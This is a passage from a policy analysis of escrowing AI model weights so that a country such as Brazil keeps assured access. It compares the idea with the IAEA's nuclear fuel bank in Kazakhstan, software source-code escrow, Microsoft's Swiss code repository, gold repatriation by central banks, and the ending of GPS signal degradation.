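Escrowed weights are meant only to guarantee supply. Russia did not put its money in Euroclear for that purpose, so other precedents fit better. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan for states that cannot get it elsewhere. Software buyers have long asked suppliers to leave their code with an escrow agent. Central banks have brought gold home from foreign vaults, and the United States has given up a way of degrading the GPS signal. Software code is the asset most like model weights, while the fuel bank is the closest to an escrow between states. No powerful government is known to have tried to stop a release from the fuel bank or from a software escrow.

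### A bank for nuclear fuel

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so other governments prefer that a country buy its fuel rather than build one. But a buyer has to worry that suppliers will cut it off in a dispute. The IAEA's fuel bank exists to reduce that worry. It resembles the bargain in which a state goes without its own frontier models in return for assured access, except that the agency's members insisted that states using the bank keep their right to enrich.

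According to the IAEA, a member state can get fuel from the bank only if all of these hold:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its power stations.
- It cannot get the fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found that it had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with its safeguards.
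- It has an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether the state qualifies and keeps the Board informed. The state then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further or re-export it without the IAEA's consent.

The American non-profit NTI, which helped to found the bank, describes the Director General as a neutral third party applying known criteria. An escrow could copy this arrangement, since one official applying set criteria is harder to pressure than a committee of governments that has to vote. But the fourth criterion weakens the protection, because the Board consists of governments, and those hostile to the applicant could try to disqualify it by raising a question about its safeguards.

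Kazakhstan has promised the IAEA much more than Belgium promised Russia. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) sets out the host agreement, which makes the uranium the IAEA's property and forbids Kazakhstan to search, requisition, confiscate or otherwise interfere with it through courts, officials or legislation. By contrast, the immunity of Russia's central bank may protect its money only from courts. The IAEA can also put its own locks and seals on the property. Kazakh regulators and the plant's staff may enter for their normal duties or in an emergency, but the plant must report each visit to the IAEA.

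An international organisation with such immunity would be a better trustee for Brazil than a Singaporean company, but the immunity is still only a promise by the host. If Kazakhstan broke it, the IAEA would have to go to arbitration. One side can take six months to name its arbitrator, and if the two arbitrators can't agree on a third within another six months, the President of the International Court of Justice would appoint one. An escrowed model might be worth very little by then.

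Exporting uranium under the agreement is slow even when everybody cooperates. The agreement exempts the uranium from export bans, but the IAEA has to give Kazakhstan at least 90 days' notice of what it intends to export. The operator of a power station that refuels every year or two can plan around that. If a model's weights were four months ahead of free models, a 90-day wait would leave the beneficiary about 7% of the original benefit, even if the wait began on the day of the model's release.

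Kazakhstan can also leave the agreement, which renews every ten years unless one side objects at least a year before the term ends. The first term ends on 31 January 2027. A year would be plenty of time to move a few drives of weights to another host, which would be easier than moving 90 tonnes of uranium.

### Who else could stop the fuel?

Some supplier states wanted the IAEA to ask for their consent before passing on uranium they had sold to it. The IAEA's secretariat refused, because a guarantee that depended on the supplier's permission would be worth little when the supplier was the problem. The former IAEA official Tariq Rauf (2015) argued that the agency should buy only from sources that accepted its conditions and attached none of their own.

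This is probably the bank's most useful lesson for escrow. If Washington keeps its re-export control over the deposited weights, it has the same veto that the secretariat refused to accept. The IAEA could refuse much more easily because China, France, Russia, the United States and the European company Urenco all enrich uranium commercially. It could turn down a supplier that wanted a veto and buy equivalent fuel from another. Brazil could not turn to another supplier for a particular American model.

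Transport gives other governments a possible veto too. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the railway to St Petersburg runs for several thousand kilometres. In June 2015 Russia agreed to let the uranium cross its territory without interference or restrictions. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reports that Russia's state-owned fuel trader, Tenex, signed a contract for the transit in 2018. The IAEA made a separate transit agreement with China. The second route helps, but both cross countries that are large nuclear suppliers. If Russia cut off a country's fuel, the replacement might travel through Russia. The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* also reports that Kazakhstan's own contribution to the bank, 28 cylinders, went to Russia for enrichment.

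Unlike the bank's uranium, weights don't have to cross anybody's territory by rail, but after release both need equipment that the trustee doesn't supply. The bank stores uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must turn into fuel for a particular reactor, and weights need suitable chips. A state that could get the uranium but not the finished fuel would be as badly off as Brazil would be with the weights and nowhere to run them.

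### A guarantee nobody has used

No country appears to have drawn on the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank, so the IAEA has never had to test a release, though it has tested the storage thoroughly. *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (The Astana Times) reports that the plant housing the bank had received no request since the bank opened in December 2019. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026) reports that all 60 cylinders were still in place in January 2026, and that specialists had checked their seams and valves with ultrasound in 2023 and 2024. *Mission complete* (Ulba Metallurgical Plant, 2025) describes a further IAEA review of safety and security in September 2025.

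An unused guarantee may still deter suppliers from cutting a country off, because they have less to gain if the country has a reserve to fall back on. But the uranium bank is also small. It holds enough for about three reactor refuellings, while Rauf counted more than 380 a year on the ordinary market. Most countries may never have needed it.

Or they may doubt that it would help. When the IAEA approved the bank in 2010, John Ritch, who then led the nuclear industry's trade association, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* that nobody had explained why governments that had denied fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA. The bank partly avoids this problem because the IAEA already owns the uranium, so nobody has to agree to sell it. An escrow could do the same for a model it already holds, but not for the next one.

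Uranium also suits a bank better than weights do. It does not deteriorate in storage, and inspectors can weigh it to see whether any is missing. At the bank's maximum enrichment of 4.95%, it cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. A released model, if dangerous at all, is dangerous as delivered, and nobody can count the copies.

Being able to copy weights is an advantage when several countries are cut off at once, though. They would have to compete for the bank's fuel, which is enough to fill one large reactor. One escrowed model could serve all of them if the contract allowed it and they had the chips to run it.

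### Source code left with an agent

A company that buys business software usually gets a version that its machines can run but its programmers cannot easily repair. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the buyer may be left with a program nobody can fix. Many buyers therefore ask the supplier to deposit the source code, the version programmers write and edit, with an escrow agent.

Typical triggers for releasing the code are the supplier's bankruptcy and its failure to maintain the software. The buyer tells the agent that a trigger has occurred, and the agent tells the supplier. The supplier then has a short period to object, often ten working days. If it objects, the agent usually keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

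This works best when the supplier has collapsed and nobody is left to object. In the Brazilian case, the developer would still be in business and might be under orders from Washington. It could object to every request, causing weeks of delay while the model's lead shrinks, without any government acting against the trustee. Brazil should allow objections only on facts that an arbitrator can check in a few days, such as whether the service really stopped.

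The evidence on the deposits themselves is dated but discouraging. Iron Mountain, then a leading escrow agent, reported in the 2000s that about 97% of the deposits it had analysed were incomplete, and that about 74% needed more help from the supplier before anyone could turn the code into a working program. Iron Mountain sold this kind of checking, so it had an interest in finding faults, and the deposits it analysed may not have been typical. But it is easy to see why deposits would be incomplete, since a supplier's own engineers already have the right tools and settings on their computers and may not notice that the deposit lacks them.

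Weights should do better, because nobody has to build the model from source. Developers of open-weight models regularly publish files that strangers get running within days, which shows that a complete deposit is possible when the developer wants people to use it. A developer that hoped the release would never happen would have less reason to be careful, so Brazil needs the trial run before the deposit goes into storage.

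Even a perfect deposit may not be enough for software that needs constant repair, because the buyer has to find programmers who can understand somebody else's code. A model needs less repair, since it keeps working without changes, but the software around it still needs security fixes.

The law has generally helped the customer. Since 1988 American bankruptcy law has let customers keep their rights to licensed software, including rights under a related escrow agreement, when the supplier's estate tries to cancel the licence. This protects them from a failing supplier and its creditors, but it was not meant to limit the American government, which is the main danger to Brazil.

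### Microsoft's copy in Switzerland

In April 2025 Microsoft announced the Swiss copy of its code, which applies escrow to a dispute between governments. If Microsoft had to suspend its services in Europe, its European partners would have the legal right to use the code. Microsoft also said its contracts with European governments would require it to contest any suspension order.

Microsoft said its plan would apply if "a court" required it to suspend services, but the order that stopped Fable and Mythos came from a cabinet secretary. Read literally, the plan might not begin until Microsoft had challenged such an order and lost. Microsoft's contracts with its partners may be broader than the announcement, but Brazil should make sure that its own contract covers an order from any official.

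In February 2026 Microsoft still described the Swiss copy in the future tense, saying "We will store back-up copies". *One year on*, the progress report Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel published that April, does not mention the repository. It says that the promise to contest a suspension is now legally binding in contracts with European governments. It also announces a partnership with Delos Cloud, a German provider of cloud services to the public sector, to keep services running in a crisis.

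The omission does not prove that the repository is empty, since Microsoft might have filled it and preferred not to draw attention to it. But a company reporting on its promises had good reason to mention one it had kept, and European governments cannot rely on a deposit that nobody independent has confirmed. In a weight escrow, the inspectors' record would show whether the deposit had been made.

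A full repository would still leave Microsoft open to an American order. The promise binds Microsoft Corporation, an American company, and its subsidiaries, and a European board of directors and a Swiss vault do not change that. Washington could forbid Microsoft to hand over the code, and as Chavez noted, Microsoft's contracts would not prevent that. If the partners already had the code, Washington could forbid Microsoft to send them updates or answer their questions. It could also threaten the partners. SAP, which owns Delos, does a lot of business in the United States.

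Microsoft told a French hearing in 2025 of a similar limit on its promises about data. Kelly recalls in *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments* that the company said it "cannot guarantee" French customers' data against an American legal demand. This concerned reading data rather than cutting off a service, but the reason is the same: Microsoft has to obey American law.

The progress report also describes systems Microsoft sells that run AI models on the customer's own machines with no outside connection, which is closer to what Brazil needs. A customer already running a model does not have to ask anyone to release it. Washington could still stop updates and new sales, and the systems would help Brazil only if they included the models it wants.

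### Gold in the central bank's own vault

A central bank that brings its gold home no longer depends on a foreign custodian, which is the monetary equivalent of keeping a usable copy of the weights. In 2011 Venezuela's government ordered home most of the gold it kept abroad, and about 160 tonnes had arrived by early 2012. It later tried to withdraw about 31 tonnes from the Bank of England and could not. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, and the English courts spent years considering who could give instructions for the gold. Meanwhile, the government in Caracas sold gold from its own vaults despite US sanctions on the trade.

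Britain denied the government in Caracas access to the gold by recognising a different person as the owner's representative, without ordering a freeze or confiscating anything. A country hosting escrowed weights could do the same to a beneficiary country after a disputed election or a coup. The contract should therefore name the office that can request a release and specify who decides if two people claim to hold that office.

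Gold stored at home can still be hard to spend. Russia had about 2,300 tonnes in its own vaults when the freeze began in 2022. The G7 countries then banned imports of Russian gold, which left Russia with fewer places to sell it. Weights are easier to use than gold because a state doesn't have to find a buyer for them. It can run the model itself on chips it already has.

Stored model weights become outdated, while gold reserves can gain value. The price of gold more than doubled between the start of the freeze in February 2022 and the end of 2025. A state that had instead stored the best AI model of February 2022 would own a model older than ChatGPT.

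Central banks seem to respond to sanctions by holding more gold. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell found a link between sanctions and gold's share of reserves. They identify 14 countries, all emerging markets, that bought gold and raised its share by at least five percentage points over two decades. The European Central Bank reported in 2025 that five of the ten largest yearly increases in gold's share since 1999 were in countries that had faced sanctions in the same year or the year before.

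Sanctions are only part of the explanation. Arslanalp and his co-authors also find that central banks turn to gold when the economy is volatile and other assets pay little. A rise in the gold price increases its share of reserves even if nobody buys any, which makes the European Central Bank's count harder to interpret. But central banks have also bought more gold, with purchases of more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade, according to the World Gold Council, an industry body. They bought roughly 860 tonnes in 2025.

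These figures show how much gold central banks own, but gold held in London is as exposed to a British order as a deposit there. The evidence on where they keep it is weaker. In the World Gold Council's 2025 survey, 59% of the central banks that answered kept at least some gold at home, up from 41% a year earlier. Part of that jump probably reflects a change in which banks answered. India's central bank publishes more reliable figures, which show that it held 301 of its 795 tonnes at home in March 2023 (38%) and 576 of 880 tonnes in September 2025 (65%). India was not under sanctions, and the bank's governor said in 2024 that the country had room in its vaults and that nobody should read more into the move.

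Bringing gold home takes time and requires the custodian's cooperation. Even with the full agreement of two allies, Germany's central bank took from 2013 to 2017 to move 674 tonnes from New York and Paris, and it left more than a third of its gold in New York. A trustee could send a model to Brazil overnight, but Brazil would need the developer's agreement. Germany already owned its gold and could ask for it at any time.

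### A satellite signal without a degrade switch

The United States used to add errors to the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons accurately. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American forces used a separate encrypted signal.

The errors stopped in 2000. The decision to build satellites without the function came in 2007, but the first of them did not launch until December 2018, so for eighteen years the guarantee was mostly a policy.

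The US government gave up this power after it had become less useful. The US Coast Guard was already broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error for ships near the coast. The military had also shown it could deny the signal in one region without degrading it worldwide, and it kept that ability. By analogy, the United States would most readily give up control over a model that free models had nearly matched, or one it could still make useless by withholding chips.

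The civilian GPS signal was also hard to withhold from just one country. The satellites broadcast to every receiver in view, so degrading the signal over Brazil would have affected Brazil's neighbours and any American ships nearby. Blocking an escrow release would have no such side effects.

Other powers did not think the promise was enough. The European Union went ahead with its own system, Galileo, and China built BeiDou. Receivers that use these systems can keep working if the United States denies GPS in a region, provided it does not jam the other signals too. Europe could afford this because a navigation system, though expensive, does not need a better replacement every few months.

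The United States also still runs GPS. Its newest satellites can no longer add the old errors, but it could in principle stop transmitting. A model that ran on Brazil's own chips and needed no licence renewal or remote check could not be shut off that way.

### The precedents compared

Weights are easy to copy and to deliver early. They become outdated within months and may be dangerous if they spread, and several governments and companies can still block their use. None of these precedents has all those features.

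| Precedent | Can it be copied? | Can it be delivered in advance? | Does it lose value? | Is it dangerous if spread? | Who can still block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reserves | No | No, because the final payment still needs an institution in the currency's home system | Slowly, through inflation | It can pay for weapons | The host state, and the currency's issuer |
| IAEA fuel bank | No | Yes, if a state buys and stores fuel early | Very little | Only after further enrichment | The Director General, Kazakhstan, the transit states and fuel factories |
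| Source-code escrow | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the software and its surroundings change | Somewhat, because attackers can search it for flaws | The supplier by objecting, the agent's host state and the supplier's state |
| Gold brought home | No | Yes, by moving it before a dispute | Its price varies, but it does not become obsolete | It can pay for weapons | No foreign custodian, though sanctions can put off buyers |
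| Civil GPS signal | Any number of receivers can use it at once | No, because the satellites must keep transmitting | No, while the satellites are maintained | It can guide weapons | The United States, by regional denial or by switching it off |
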